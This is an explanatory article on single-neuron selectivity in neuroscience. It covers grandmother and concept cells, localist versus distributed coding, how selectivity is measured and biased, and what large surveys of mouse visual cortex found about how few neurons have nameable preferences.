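# Single-neuron selectivity: why most neurons do not stand for nameable things

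## What it would mean for a neuron to stand for something

Single-neuron selectivity is how much the firing of one neuron, or nerve cell, differs between the stimuli, actions or situations that an experimenter tests. Some neurons fire for one thing that a short phrase can name, such as an edge at one angle or a particular actor's face. Neuroscientists found many of these cases early, partly because they were looking for them. When they record neurons without selecting for such cases, most either respond to nothing in the test or respond to mixtures that no short phrase describes. Researchers have had much the same difficulty with the units of artificial neural networks, which are simple computing elements loosely modelled on neurons. The finding matters to anyone trying to work out what a brain or network represents by examining one element at a time.

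### Spikes, cortex and electrodes

A neuron keeps a small voltage across its membrane. When input from other neurons pushes that voltage past a threshold, it jumps by about a tenth of a volt and falls back within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called a spike, travels along the neuron's output fibre and affects the cells at the far end. One neuron's spikes are all nearly alike, so only their number and timing vary. Researchers usually summarize them by the firing rate, the number of spikes per second. Many neurons fire a few spikes per second or fewer at rest, and some fire more than fifty per second when something excites them.

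Much of the evidence on selectivity comes from the cerebral cortex, a folded sheet of tissue a few millimetres thick that covers the two halves of the brain. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex mainly at the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head in people, and then pass through a series of other areas. Neuroscientists call a neuron "high-level" when many processing steps separate it from the eyes, ears or skin. The medial temporal lobe, on the inner side of the brain near the ears, is about as far from the senses as these pathways go. It includes the hippocampus. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides can no longer form lasting memories of facts and events.

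To record one neuron, a researcher lowers an electrode into the tissue. The electrode is a wire thinner than a hair, insulated except at the tip. Close to a cell, the tip picks up a faint signal from each spike. If several cells are within range, the researcher sorts their spikes by size and shape. This method can't detect a cell that never fires, and an experimenter who moves the electrode until something fires will end up with a sample of active cells. This bias matters a good deal for the counts discussed below.

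### How a cell gets a name

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from a cell in the primary visual cortex of an anaesthetised cat while projecting spots onto a screen from glass slides. The cell barely responded to the spots, but it fired strongly when they slid the glass into the projector. They worked out that it was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the slide cast across the screen. The cell fired only when the shadow lay at a particular angle.

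The standard way to describe such a cell is to show the animal a bar at many angles and plot the cell's firing rate against the angle. Suppose an upright bar produces 40 spikes per second, a bar tilted by 20 degrees produces 20, and a horizontal bar produces 2, which is also the rate with a blank screen. The plot has one peak, at upright, so the cell is called a "vertical" cell. Orientation-selective cells are common in some parts of the brain. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, cites a study of ferrets in which 84% of the neurons in one layer of the primary visual cortex were selective for orientation.

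But the name omits some of what determines the cell's firing. Our vertical cell fires only when the bar falls on one small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field, and its rate also depends on contrast. If it fires 20 spikes per second, the cause may be a high-contrast bar tilted by 20 degrees or a faint upright one, and we would need to record other cells with different preferred angles to distinguish them. So even in this textbook case, the name describes well what drives the cell best, but we can't reliably use it to infer what is in front of the animal when the cell fires at a middling rate.

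### Barlow's doctrine and the grandmother cell

The idea that sensory cells detect particular things began with studies of frogs. In 1953 the British physiologist Horace Barlow described cells in the frog's retina that seemed suited to detecting insects. Six years later Jerome Lettvin and colleagues at MIT reported that the retina's output cells fall into five classes, each responding to a different pattern in space and time. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalled that he and Keffer Hartline, who had also worked on these cells, doubted much of this at first.

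In 1972 Barlow made a much bolder proposal in "Single Units and Sensation", which opens with five "dogmas" (listed in The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*). The fourth is the one that later writers argue about. It holds that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large stock of high-level neurons, and that each of these corresponds to a pattern of outside events about as complex as the events that a word names. The fifth adds that faster firing in such a neuron means greater certainty that its pattern is present.

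This idea combines two separate claims, that only a few high-level neurons are active at any moment and that each active neuron has a meaning on the scale of a word. Either could be true without the other. For example, only a few neurons might be active at a time, but each might correspond to something nobody has a word for.

Barlow wrote of many "cardinal" cells, a few of which are active at once and together represent a perception. A scene with a dog asleep under a table would involve a handful of them. He adapted the name from William James, who in 1890 had discussed a "pontifical" cell, a single neuron in which all of a person's experience would come together.

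The Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski had already proposed something similar in 1967, as a serious hypothesis about anatomy. He argued that high-level cells, which he called "gnostic neurons", each respond to one unitary percept, such as a familiar face, and that cells for the same kind of percept are grouped in particular regions of cortex. This would explain why some patients with local brain damage stop recognising faces but still recognise other objects.

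The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke Lettvin told a class at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon had located several thousand "mother cells" in the brain that responded only to a mother, whether she was alive or stuffed, upright or upside down, in a photograph or in caricature. The surgeon removed all of them from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's 1969 novel, which cured him, and then moved on to grandmother cells.

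In its usual sense, a grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that fires for one concept, however it appears, and for nothing else. An experimenter can use a few dozen pictures to test whether a cell responds to the grandmother in different views, but cannot fully test whether it responds only to her, because nobody can show a subject everything else. Many cells can stand for the same concept under this definition, and the surgeon in Lettvin's story had to remove thousands.

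For decades, the idea of grandmother cells appeared in textbooks mainly as a view to refute. In 2005 the neuroscientist Ed Connor remarked that no one wanted to be accused of believing in them. The idea became respectable to discuss again because of a report that year on concept cells, neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that fire for one person or place across very different pictures.

### Localist and distributed representation

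These proposals rest on a more general distinction between two ways a set of neurons, or of artificial units, can represent things. In a localist representation, a single unit stands for one thing on its own. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units stands for one thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. For example, four units that can each be on (1) or off (0) could represent four objects in either way.

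| Object | Localist code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 1000 | 1100 |
| key | 0100 | 0110 |
| apple | 0010 | 0011 |
| shoe | 0001 | 1001 |

With the localist code, an observer who can see only the first unit knows whether the cup is there. With the distributed code, the same observer learns only that the object is the cup or the shoe, and has to look at a second unit to find out which.

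Both codes have drawbacks. Four on-off units have sixteen possible patterns, but the localist code uses only four of them. With twenty units, it uses twenty of more than a million. If the first unit fails, the localist code can no longer represent the cup, while the four distributed patterns remain distinct on the other three units. However, the distributed code can be ambiguous when two objects appear at once. The cup and apple together turn on all four units, and so do the key and shoe, so the code can't distinguish the two pairs. The localist code gives them different patterns, 1010 and 0101.

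The small example also shows where the definitions become unclear, since a unit in a distributed code can still have a name. The first distributed unit is on for the cup and the shoe, and someone might well call it the unit for hollow things. The second unit in the same code is on for the cup and the key, which have nothing obvious in common to name it after.

Roy makes the same point with a model of reading that James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981. The model has one layer of units for parts of letters, one for letters and one for words. Each letter unit becomes active for every word that contains its letter, and every word activates several letter units. The letter layer is therefore distributed by the test of shared participation, yet each letter unit has a clear meaning by itself. Roy concludes that shared participation is a property of the whole model, and that the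 only real test of a localist unit is whether an observer can interpret it without looking at the others.

The milder conclusion that a code is localist or distributed with respect to something seems safer. The letter layer is localist for letters and distributed for words. Similarly, Barlow's cardinal cells are a localist code for word-sized events and a distributed one for whole scenes. Roy also argues that localist representation is widespread in the brain, from the retina upwards, but many neuroscientists dispute this. The dispute is partly about data, but it also comes from a definition that counts both a cell that detects edges and a cell that detects one's grandmother as localist.

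### Semantic transparency

The philosopher Andy Clark coined a term that is useful for asking whether units stand for nameable things. In *Microcognition* (1989), he called a system "semantically transparent" when the items it computes with match up neatly with the concepts people ordinarily use to describe the task. One of his examples is BACON, a program that searched tables of measurements for scientific laws. Its data structures held quantities such as a planet's distance from the sun and the time it takes to orbit, and a reader who knew the problem could look inside and recognise them.

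Clark used the term to separate two schools. *Microfunctionalism*, a paper on the same theme, associates classical cognitivism, which views the mind as a manipulator of "chunky, quite high-level, symbols", with building semantically transparent systems. It associates connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units, with deliberately avoiding them. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* had described the connectionist side similarly in 1988, saying that the numerical variables in such a network correspond to fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use.

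In his book, Clark used "semantically transparent" to describe whole systems, which could be more or less transparent. The term is narrower when applied to one neuron. A neuron is semantically transparent, or "nameable", if its firing follows a single event or concept that a short everyday phrase can state.

A neuron can stand for something that has no name. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark borrows a distinction between "calibrational" and "translational" content from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. A physical state has calibrational content X if it repeatedly and reliably indicates that X is present in the surroundings. For example, a certain height of red alcohol in a thermometer has the calibrational content "0°C". Translational content is much more demanding, because it requires mapping a whole system of inner states onto the sentences of a public language. A neuron that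 fires reliably for some blend of curvature and texture has calibrational content, though no language has a word for the blend.

Reliable indication is a weak criterion because it doesn't require the rest of the brain to use the signal, but most recording experiments can test it. It also separates two easily confused questions: whether a neuron has a nameable content and whether the person has the concept. Clark argues that crediting someone with a belief is a comment on a broad set of skills and likely actions, and that the inner causes of these may be scattered and look nothing like the belief. A person could know who their grandmother is without having any neuron that could be labeled with her name.

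### Three different claims

The statement that most neurons do not stand for nameable things can rest on any of these claims about a given neuron:

- It responds to nothing that the experimenter tested.
- It responds, but to nothing nameable.
- It responds to several nameable things at once.

Writers often slide from one to another, and they have quite different consequences.

Whether a neuron responds in an experiment depends on both the neuron and what is tested. A cell that stays at its resting rate through a hundred photographs might fire at the next one, at a sound, or when the animal starts to run. A true grandmother cell would also appear unresponsive in almost every experiment, and Barlow's doctrine holds that most high-level neurons are inactive most of the time. Finding a large share of unresponsive neurons therefore does little to refute the doctrine, and does not confirm it either.

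A neuron that responds to nothing nameable is a more direct problem for Barlow. Suppose a cell fires for the same eleven photographs out of a hundred on every repetition, but nobody can find a phrase that covers those eleven and excludes the rest. The cell is clearly selective and carries information about the pictures, but no known word or phrase expresses what it responds to. That judgement depends on the ingenuity of whoever is looking for the phrase, and someone may find a better description later.

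Other neurons respond to several nameable things, so no single name obviously fits. Roy mentions a cell in the human medial temporal lobe that fired for the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not for other landmarks, and another that fired for a spider and a snake but not for other animals. Each cell might have two meanings, or it might have one that the experimenters had not thought to name, such as "famous tower" or "frightening animal". Testing more towers and more frightening animals would help to decide. A single meaning is harder to find when a neuron's firing rate depends both on the picture on a screen and on whether the animal is moving its paw. Each influence has a name, but we cannot tell from the firing rate alone which of them is at work.

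Each of these claims needs its own kind of experiment, so the later evidence bears on them differently. Estimating how many neurons respond to nothing requires recordings that do not favour active cells and a wide range of things for the cells to respond to. To show that a neuron's preferences have no name, an experimenter needs to present many varied stimuli and make a fair attempt to describe the ones that make it respond. An experimenter can detect mixtures only by varying several things independently. A study that changes only the angle of a bar cannot reveal a neuron that combines angle with running speed, however many neurons it includes.

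## How a neuron's selectivity is measured

Researchers infer a neuron's selectivity from recordings. They record a voltage or a change in brightness, estimate from it when the neuron fired, average over repeated presentations of a stimulus and apply a statistical test. They make choices at each step, and some can change whether the same cell counts as responsive or selective.

### From raw recordings to spikes

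When an electrode picks up several cells at once, researchers separate their spikes with a procedure called spike sorting. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015) describes the usual steps. Software filters the signal, typically keeping frequencies between 300 and 3,000 hertz, and marks each point where the voltage exceeds about three to five times the estimated noise. It stores two or three milliseconds of signal around each point, describes the shape of each waveform with a few numbers, and groups similar shapes into clusters. Ideally, each cluster contains the spikes of one neuron.

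Spike-sorting software often fails to separate the spikes of different neurons. A neuron cannot fire twice within about two milliseconds, so a cluster with many shorter gaps must contain spikes from more than one cell, but a cluster without such gaps may still be a mixture. Rey and colleagues point out that neighbouring neurons in the human hippocampus can fire for unrelated concepts. If the software merges a cell that fires for one actor with a neighbour that fires for a famous building, the result looks like a single neuron that responds to both.

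Calcium imaging avoids this kind of sorting. Calcium enters a neuron when it spikes, so researchers use animals whose neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, and they film the cells through a microscope. They can see every cell in view that makes the protein, even one that never fires. But brightness is a slow and indirect signal of spiking. Most studies take between 1 and 30 frames per second, and a single spike often leaves no visible trace. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, cite test recordings in which a standard detection method missed about three-quarters of the tenth-of-a-second intervals in which a neuron had fired. Bursts of spikes, however, produce disproportionately large signals.

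### Tuning curves

A neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the same stimulus appears, so experimenters present each stimulus many times and average the spike counts. Plotting these averages against the stimulus gives a tuning curve. The curve for the "vertical" cell described earlier has a single peak at upright.

Experimenters also average over time within each presentation, which can hide changes in what a cell responds to. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from face-selective cells in macaque monkeys that viewed nearly 3,000 pictures of faces and objects. In one region, about a tenth of a second after a face appeared, 62% of the cells reversed their tuning to the main dimensions along which the pictures varied. Averaging the response from 50 to 220 milliseconds mixes the early and late tuning.

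Calcium imaging can also hide slower changes in selectivity. *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* (2020) reports that, in a motor area of the mouse cortex, 31% of neurons changed their selectivity partway through a trial in spike recordings, but only 3 to 5% did in imaging.

### Deciding whether a cell responds

The simplest test of responsiveness compares a cell's average firing rate while a stimulus is on with its average rate while the screen is blank, so it can miss a cell that responds strongly without changing its average. *A parameter-free statistical test for neuronal responsiveness* (Montijn, Seignette and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron that fired a quick burst when the stimulus appeared and then dropped to a lower rate. The burst and the drop cancelled out in the average, and a standard t-test on 480 trials found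 no significant difference (p = 0.40).

The ZETA-test, an alternative to the t-test, uses the timing of the spikes. It lines up all the trials at stimulus onset, tracks how the spikes accumulate over time, and finds the largest departure from the straight line that a steady rate would give. It then repeats the calculation many times with the onset times randomly shifted, to see how large a departure chance would produce. For the same neuron, it gave a p-value of about 4 in a billion. Applied to the same recordings of 119 neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex, the t-test found 77% responsive to moving stripes and the ZETA-test found 93%.

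### The false-alarm problem

A test can also give false positives. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 neurons that respond to none of 100 images, tests every neuron with every image, and counts a response whenever p is below 0.001. Even at this threshold, about 100 of the 100,000 tests will be positive by chance. The probability that a given neuron passes at least one test is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so about 95 neurons will appear to respond to at least one image.

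About 91 of those 95 neurons will seem to respond to exactly one image out of 100, so chance alone can produce cells that look as selective as grandmother cells. The best way to catch these errors is to show the image again, since only about one in a thousand of the false responses would pass the same test on new trials.

Montijn and colleagues randomly shifted the stimulus times in their data, so that no real responses remained, and then applied a separate t-test to each of 24 directions of motion at p = 0.05. More than half of the neurons still counted as responsive. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests corrected the excess of false positives, but it also made the t-test miss more of the real responses.

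Choosing a neuron's best stimulus after seeing its responses has a similar effect. Siegle and colleagues count a neuron as responsive to moving stripes if it responds significantly (p < 0.05) on at least 25% of the presentations of its preferred stripes, which means at least four out of 15. If the stripes were chosen in advance, an unresponsive neuron would pass about 0.5% of the time. But the preferred stripes are chosen from 40 combinations of direction and speed, so up to about a fifth of unresponsive neurons could pass by chance if the presentations are independent.

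### Putting a number on selectivity

Once a cell counts as responsive, researchers usually summarize its tuning curve with an index. A common index for orientation is the firing rate at the best angle minus the rate at the perpendicular angle, divided by the sum of the two rates. Our vertical cell fires 40 spikes per second for an upright bar and 2 for a horizontal one, so it scores 38/42, or about 0.9.

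For two categories, such as faces and objects, a common index is d′ ("d-prime"), the difference between the average responses to each, divided by the responses' typical spread. Shi and colleagues found that 54.5% of the visually responsive cells in one face region had a d′ of at least 0.2. This threshold is low, because if the responses follow bell curves of equal width, a cell with a d′ of 0.2 fires more for a random face than for a random object only about 56% of the time.

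The Treves-Rolls sparseness, named after Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, works for any set of stimuli:

a = (mean rate)² / (mean of the squared rates)

The measure equals 1 if the neuron fires equally for every stimulus and 1/n if the neuron fires for only one of n stimuli, so lower values mean greater selectivity. The table gives four examples with ten stimuli.

| Rates for ten stimuli (spikes per second) | Mean | Mean of squares | a |
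|---|---|---|---|
| all ten at 10 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| one at 10, nine at 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| one at 10, nine at 2 | 2.8 | 13.6 | 0.58 |
| one at 8, nine at 0 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 0.1 |

The last two rows could describe the same neuron. If it fires 2 spikes per second with nothing on the screen, nine of the stimuli had no effect on it, and subtracting this baseline from every rate turns the third row into the fourth. The neuron responds to one stimulus in ten either way, but leaving the baseline in moves the index more than halfway towards the value for no selectivity.

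Subtracting the baseline makes a large difference in real data. *Cortical coding* (Rolls, 2017) describes 14 neurons from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a high-level visual area, tested with 23 faces and 45 other images. The average sparseness was 0.65 with raw rates and 0.33 after subtracting the baseline. A neuron that fired for only one of the 68 images would have scored about 0.015, and none scored near that. Rolls prefers raw rates for some purposes because they are what the next neuron receives. This makes sense for studying what signal the cell transmits, but the corrected figure is more informative about how many of the images affected it.

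Both figures leave out the neurons that did not respond. Rolls reports that these outnumbered the responding neurons by at least ten to one, and notes that the sparseness of the whole population must be much lower. As a rough estimate, adding ten zeros to the formula for every responding neuron divides a by eleven, which lowers 0.33 to 0.03.

Some researchers use a version called lifetime sparseness, (1 − a)/(1 − 1/n), which increases with selectivity instead of decreasing. It is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every stimulus and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. A high sparseness value can therefore mean a selective neuron in one paper and an unselective neuron in another.

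### Encoding models

A selectivity index measures how uneven a cell's responses are, but doesn't identify what the cell responds to. To find that out, researchers often build an encoding model, a formula that predicts the firing rate from measured features of the stimulus. The simplest kind describes each picture as a list of feature values, multiplies each value by a weight, and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights using some pictures and test the predictions on others.

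The usual score is the variance explained, or R², which is 1 minus the mean squared prediction error divided by the variance of the responses. A model that predicts every response exactly scores 1. One that does no better than guessing the cell's average rate scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If 40% of the variance in the measured rates is noise, even a perfect model of the cell can't score above 0.6.

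Shi and colleagues described their pictures with 60 features taken from AlexNet, an artificial network trained to classify photographs. A model that weighted these features explained 62% of the variance in one cell's responses to objects and 54% in its responses to faces, but the weights for faces and objects pointed in nearly opposite directions. Across the population, weights fitted to objects could not predict the responses to faces at all. A tuning curve measured with one kind of stimulus may therefore predict responses to another kind poorly.

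A good score also doesn't make a neuron nameable, since a list of 60 weights may not match any everyday phrase. Naming the neuron requires a short description that predicts its firing nearly as well as the list does.

### Which neurons enter the sample

For decades, most researchers moved the electrode by hand, which biased their recordings towards active cells. They often showed the animal a search stimulus as they advanced the electrode. *More than expected*, a study of the monkey's lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, cites an earlier suggestion that this practice favours "user-preferred neurons".

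Researchers also tend to pursue cells with large, stable spikes and abandon those with smaller, less stable spikes, which are harder to keep recording from, according to *Slowly-Conducting Pyramidal Tract Neurons in Macaque and Rat*. The researchers in that study deliberately avoided cells with large spikes and thought they would otherwise have recorded fewer cells with small ones.

Recording with single electrodes probably picks up too many selective cells. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, the Columbia University statistician Liam Paninski argues that single electrodes can miss quieter neighbouring cells that respond to a range of stimuli. Siegle and colleagues provide some support from imaging, where the most active neurons in the mouse visual cortex were also more responsive and more selective than the rest. In the human medial temporal lobe,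 however, very low resting firing rates go together with high selectivity, according to Rey and colleagues.

Newer probes reduce the bias because researchers insert them without searching for particular cells and record whichever cells are nearby. Neuropixels, a widely used design, has hundreds of recording sites along a thin silicon shank. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every seven years since the 1950s, according to a survey of 56 studies described in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026).

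Researchers discard much of what their probes record. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) inserted 699 Neuropixels probes in 139 mice. Sorting produced 621,733 clusters, of which only 75,708, or 12%, passed the tests for a well-isolated neuron. Other studies set a minimum firing rate, such as the 0.05 spikes per second in *Entorhinal cortex represents task-relevant remote locations independently of CA1*. Some, including *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information*, drop cells whose responses do not repeat reliably. These rules suit the studies' questions, but any percentage the studies report applies only to the cells that passed.

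To measure how the recording method affects selectivity, Siegle and colleagues compared 41,578 neurons recorded with calcium imaging and 11,030 recorded with Neuropixels probes, in the same five visual areas of mice that saw the same stimuli. The neurons' preferred stimuli were similar in both datasets, but a larger share of neurons responded in the probe data, and the responsive neurons were more selective in the imaging data. The researchers also grouped neurons by which of four kinds of stimulus they responded to reliably. In the imaging data, the largest group responded to none of the four. In the probe data, that group was empty, and about 40% of neurons responded to all four.

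Much of the difference in selectivity came from the calcium signal. When the researchers converted the recorded spikes into simulated calcium signals, nearly every neuron became more selective, because isolated spikes vanished and bursts grew. The conversion did not change how many neurons responded. To reconcile the two methods' shares of responsive neurons, the researchers had to drop the quietest 61 to 93% of the imaged neurons, depending on the area, or keep only the cleanest probe recordings. They concluded that probes miss quiet, unresponsive cells, and that spikes from a responsive cell can leak into the record of an unresponsive neighbour. The true share of responsive neurons probably lies between the two methods' figures.

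### The "dark matter" problem

Electrodes could miss a large majority of neurons. An electrode can pick up spikes from about 50 micrometres away, and roughly a hundred neurons lie within that distance, but Rey and colleagues report that researchers generally find fewer than ten. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, a 2022 review, credits Shoham and colleagues with suggesting that over 90% of cortical neurons are silent, which would leave them undetected by electrodes.

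The human brain already uses about 20% of the oxygen a person takes in, and *Commonly Overlooked Factors in Biocompatibility Studies of Neural Implants* relates the view that it lacks the energy for more than occasional spikes from a small share of its neurons. Silence could therefore explain the missing cells, but the electrode may also damage the tissue, and sorting software can fail to isolate neurons that do fire. Rey and colleagues review tests on simulated recordings with up to 20 neurons and find that the software isolated at most 8 to 10 and missed the slowest-firing neurons most often.

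Juxtacellular recording gives more direct evidence, because a researcher places a glass pipette against an individual cell and can therefore find cells that hardly fire. In one such study of the mouse cortex, described in the 2022 review, only 14 of 106 neurons were silent, meaning they fired less than once every 100 seconds. The review estimates from these data that about 15% of neurons in the mouse sensory cortex are silent, another 25% fire between 0.01 and 1 spike per second, and about 25% fire more than 10. It calls the dark matter problem a "non-problem" because most of the missing neurons are slow-firing rather than silent.

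That answers the original estimate fairly well, at least for the mouse sensory cortex. But selectivity is still hard to measure in slow neurons. A neuron that fires once every ten seconds will produce an average of one spike across 20 half-second presentations of a picture. Even if the picture doubles the neuron's firing rate, the researcher has almost no chance of noticing. Probes also still undercount these cells. Siegle and colleagues calculate that their probes detected about 42,000 excitatory neurons per cubic millimetre, while anatomists count about 90,000.

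### What a null result can mean

A neuron may fail every test of selectivity because the experiment did not include the stimuli it responds to. The highly selective, rarely firing cells of the human medial temporal lobe are especially easy to miss in this way.

The experiment may also have too few trials. Suppose a neuron fires 2 spikes per second at rest and 3 while a certain picture is on the screen for half a second. Over ten presentations, the expected counts are 15 spikes with the picture and 10 in an equal time without it. If the spikes arrive at random, chance typically produces a difference of about 5, so the response is undetectable. With 100 presentations, the expected counts are 150 and 100, and the difference is about three times what chance typically produces. Few animals will sit through hundreds of pictures shown 100 times each, so experimenters have to choose between showing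 more pictures and repeating each one more often.

Noise from a drifting electrode, a neighbour's spikes or the animal's changing alertness can also hide a response. Researchers can check for one by splitting the trials into two random halves and comparing the cell's responses to each stimulus. If the same stimuli produce high firing rates in both halves, the cell carries some information about them, even if no model or phrase yet describes its selectivity. If the halves don't agree, the cell may be unresponsive or the data may be too noisy to tell.

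A lack of response does not show that a cell is unimportant. NYU Langone describes rodent experiments, published in 2019, which suggest that some of the cells least active during a task may be the most important for doing it correctly.

Finally, the neuron's response to the stimulus may depend on something else. For example, a cell might have a baseline rate of 5 spikes per second, which a certain picture raises to 8 when the mouse is running and lowers to 2 when it is standing still. If the mouse runs half the time, the average response to the picture is 5, the same as the baseline. A researcher who compares average rates without recording whether the mouse was running would conclude that the cell does not respond to the picture.

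## What surveys of visual cortex found

The case for nameable neurons should be strongest in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where Hubel and Wiesel found cells selective for the angle of an edge. By the early 2000s, neuroscientists had a standard mathematical model of these cells, but Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued in 2004 and 2005 that the model accounted for only about 15% of what V1 does. Large surveys of the mouse visual cortex have since shown more about what the rest of the neurons respond to, and how many respond at all.

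### The other 85%

The standard model treats a V1 cell as a filter. It multiplies the brightness at each point of the recent image by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are positive in some parts of the cell's receptive field and negative in others. The model then scales the total by the activity of neighbouring cells and passes it through a curve that gives a firing rate. It behaves like the "vertical" cell described earlier when an upright strip of positive weights lies between two strips of negative ones.

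In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a set of slides based on a chapter with Field, Olshausen derives the figure in the title from two fractions. The first is the share of V1 neurons that experimenters had studied adequately, about 0.4. The second is the share of the variance in those neurons' responses that the standard model explained, 0.3 to 0.4. Their product is 0.12 to 0.16, which leaves roughly 85% unexplained.

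The first fraction is partly guesswork. Olshausen estimates that experimenters miss 5 to 10% of neurons because their spikes are small, another 5 to 10% because they do not respond to the usual stimuli, and 50 to 60% because they fire too rarely. If these groups did not overlap, 20 to 40% of neurons would remain. Olshausen allows for some overlap and settles on 40%, which he calls generous.

The biggest estimated loss comes from assuming that firing rates follow an exponential distribution, in which the slowest cells are the most common. If the average rate is 1 spike per second, an experimenter who skips every cell below that rate will miss 63% of the population, and the remaining cells will average 2 spikes per second. The juxtacellular recordings described earlier suggest a smaller loss, at least in mice, because only about 40% of neurons in the sensory cortex fired below 1 spike per second.

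For the second fraction, Olshausen relied on experiments with natural scenes. In one, Olshausen, Jonathan Baker and colleagues recorded from V1 in anaesthetised cats. They mapped each cell's receptive field with a flickering test pattern and used the map to predict its response to film clips. For the 20 cells on the slides, the correlations between predicted and actual responses range from 0.03 to 0.79, with a median of about 0.28. Squaring the median gives about 8% of variance explained. This version of the model left out the scaling by neighbouring cells. Another group had reported 20 to 30% for V1, so the 30 to 40% in Olshausen's calculation was again generous.

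The multiplication counts all the variance that the model misses as V1 activity that nobody understands, but some of it is noise, and some comes from activity elsewhere in the cortex. Olshausen cites an estimate that the ongoing activity of the surrounding population can account for 80% of the variance in a single V1 neuron's responses. No model that takes only the image as input could predict that part, however well it captured the cell's visual preferences. The 85% is therefore a rough indication of how far the standard model falls short, not the share of V1 neurons that lack a describable preference.

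Olshausen's complaint about stimuli has held up better. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey can take more than 10¹⁰⁰ forms, so experimenters have to choose what to show, and they had mostly chosen spots, bars and stripes. These leave out the surroundings of a real scene, so testing a cell with an isolated bar can't show how surroundings affect its response. In a 1992 experiment by James Knierim and David Van Essen, adding texture outside the receptive field lowered the responses of 122 V1 cells by 34% on average, even though the texture alone had little effect on most cells.

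A later study, *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function* (2013), addressed two of these complaints. It recorded from all the layers of V1 at once during natural movies, without selecting cells that suited the models. The researchers tried to predict responses on single trials, using both the standard models and a more flexible one that could pick up preferences the standard models miss. The layers differed clearly in how responsive their cells were and how easy those cells were to model. A researcher who sampled mainly from one layer could therefore judge the models too favourably or too harshly.

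### The Allen Brain Observatory

Much of the classic work on vision used stimuli that experimenters tuned by hand for each neuron, usually in one brain area at a time. De Vries, Siegle and Koch (2023), in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, give this as a reason for surveys without a specific hypothesis, in which every animal sees the same stimuli and the researchers keep whatever cells they find. The Allen Brain Observatory is a set of standard instruments and procedures for such surveys. Siegle and colleagues compared its calcium-imaging data with its Neuropixels data.

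The first large analysis of the imaging data, published in 2020, covered nearly 60,000 neurons from six visual areas and four layers of the cortex in 243 adult mice. The mice came from 12 genetically modified lines, which make the glowing calcium indicator in different kinds of neuron. Each mouse was awake, with its head fixed in place, and stood on a disk that let it run freely. It had no task and got no reward for looking.

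The mice saw several kinds of stimulus over three imaging sessions:

| Stimulus | What the mouse saw | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting gratings | moving stripes, each shown for 2 seconds | 15 |
| Static gratings | still stripes of varying angle, width and position, each shown for a quarter of a second | 50 |
| Natural scenes | photographs, each shown for a quarter of a second | 50 |
| Natural movies | film clips, including the opening shot of *Touch of Evil* | 10 per clip in a session |
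| Sparse noise | scattered light and dark spots, to map receptive fields | varied |

The researchers scored each neuron on four of these kinds of stimulus: the two kinds of grating, the photographs and the movies. Each score measured how often the neuron responded when its preferred example of that kind appeared. They then grouped neurons with similar combinations of scores. One group might respond reliably to movies alone, for instance, and another to photographs and movies but not to gratings.

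Under the standard model, a cell with a preferred angle responds to that angle wherever it occurs, so cells that fit the model should respond to all four kinds of stimulus. Only about a tenth of the neurons did. The largest group, about a third, responded reliably to none, and its share was larger in areas further from the eyes. Most of the remaining neurons responded to some kinds of stimulus but not others. Areas that probably belong to the motion-processing pathway had more cells that specialised in motion.

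The researchers also tried to predict each neuron's responses with models built from many small striped patches, a more flexible version of the standard model. The models best predicted cells that responded reliably to several kinds of stimulus, and did poorly for most of the others. Saskia de Vries, who led the analysis, told the Allen Institute, which runs the observatory, that cells that fit the textbook description make up a very small fraction of the total.

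The group of cells that responded to none of the stimuli attracted the most attention, but its size is among the least secure results. A cell with a real response to its best photograph could easily be placed in this group if it responded on only one presentation in ten. The comparison by Siegle and colleagues showed that the group's size also depends heavily on the recording method. The finding that most visual neurons don't fit the textbook description is more secure, because it also rests on the many cells that responded to some kinds of stimuli and not others. But this finding is also weaker in the probe recordings, where far more cells responded to all four kinds of stimuli.

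### Nearly every cell responds to a film

In the probe recordings, responsiveness looks very different when the stimulus is a film. Purandare and Mehta (2023), in *Mega-scale movie-fields in the mouse visuo-hippocampal network*, analysed recordings from 24 mice that watched the same silent 30-second clip of *Touch of Evil* 60 times. Of 6,785 neurons in the visual cortex and the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes, 96.6% were tuned to the clip, meaning that their firing was concentrated in particular moments of the film from one showing to the next. In V1 alone, the figure was 97.3%.

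Purandare and Mehta measured how unevenly each cell's spikes were spread over the clip and compared this with shuffled versions of the same data. They counted a cell as tuned if its score was more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average. About 2.3% of untuned cells would pass this test by chance, or about 160 of the 6,785, so false positives can't explain the result.

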